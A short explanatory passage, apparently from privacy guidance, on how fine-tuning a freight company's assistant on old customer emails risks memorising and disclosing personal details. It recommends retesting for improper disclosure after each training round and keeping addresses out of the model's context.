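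If Corbin Freight fine-tunes its assistant on old customer emails, it therefore takes two separate risks. The model may memorise personal details from the emails, and it may also become more likely to disclose details that the account system supplies later. The company should repeat its tests for improper disclosure after each round of fine-tuning, even if the new training data contain no personal details. Rules that keep Marrow's street address out of the context would still work, because they do not depend on the model.
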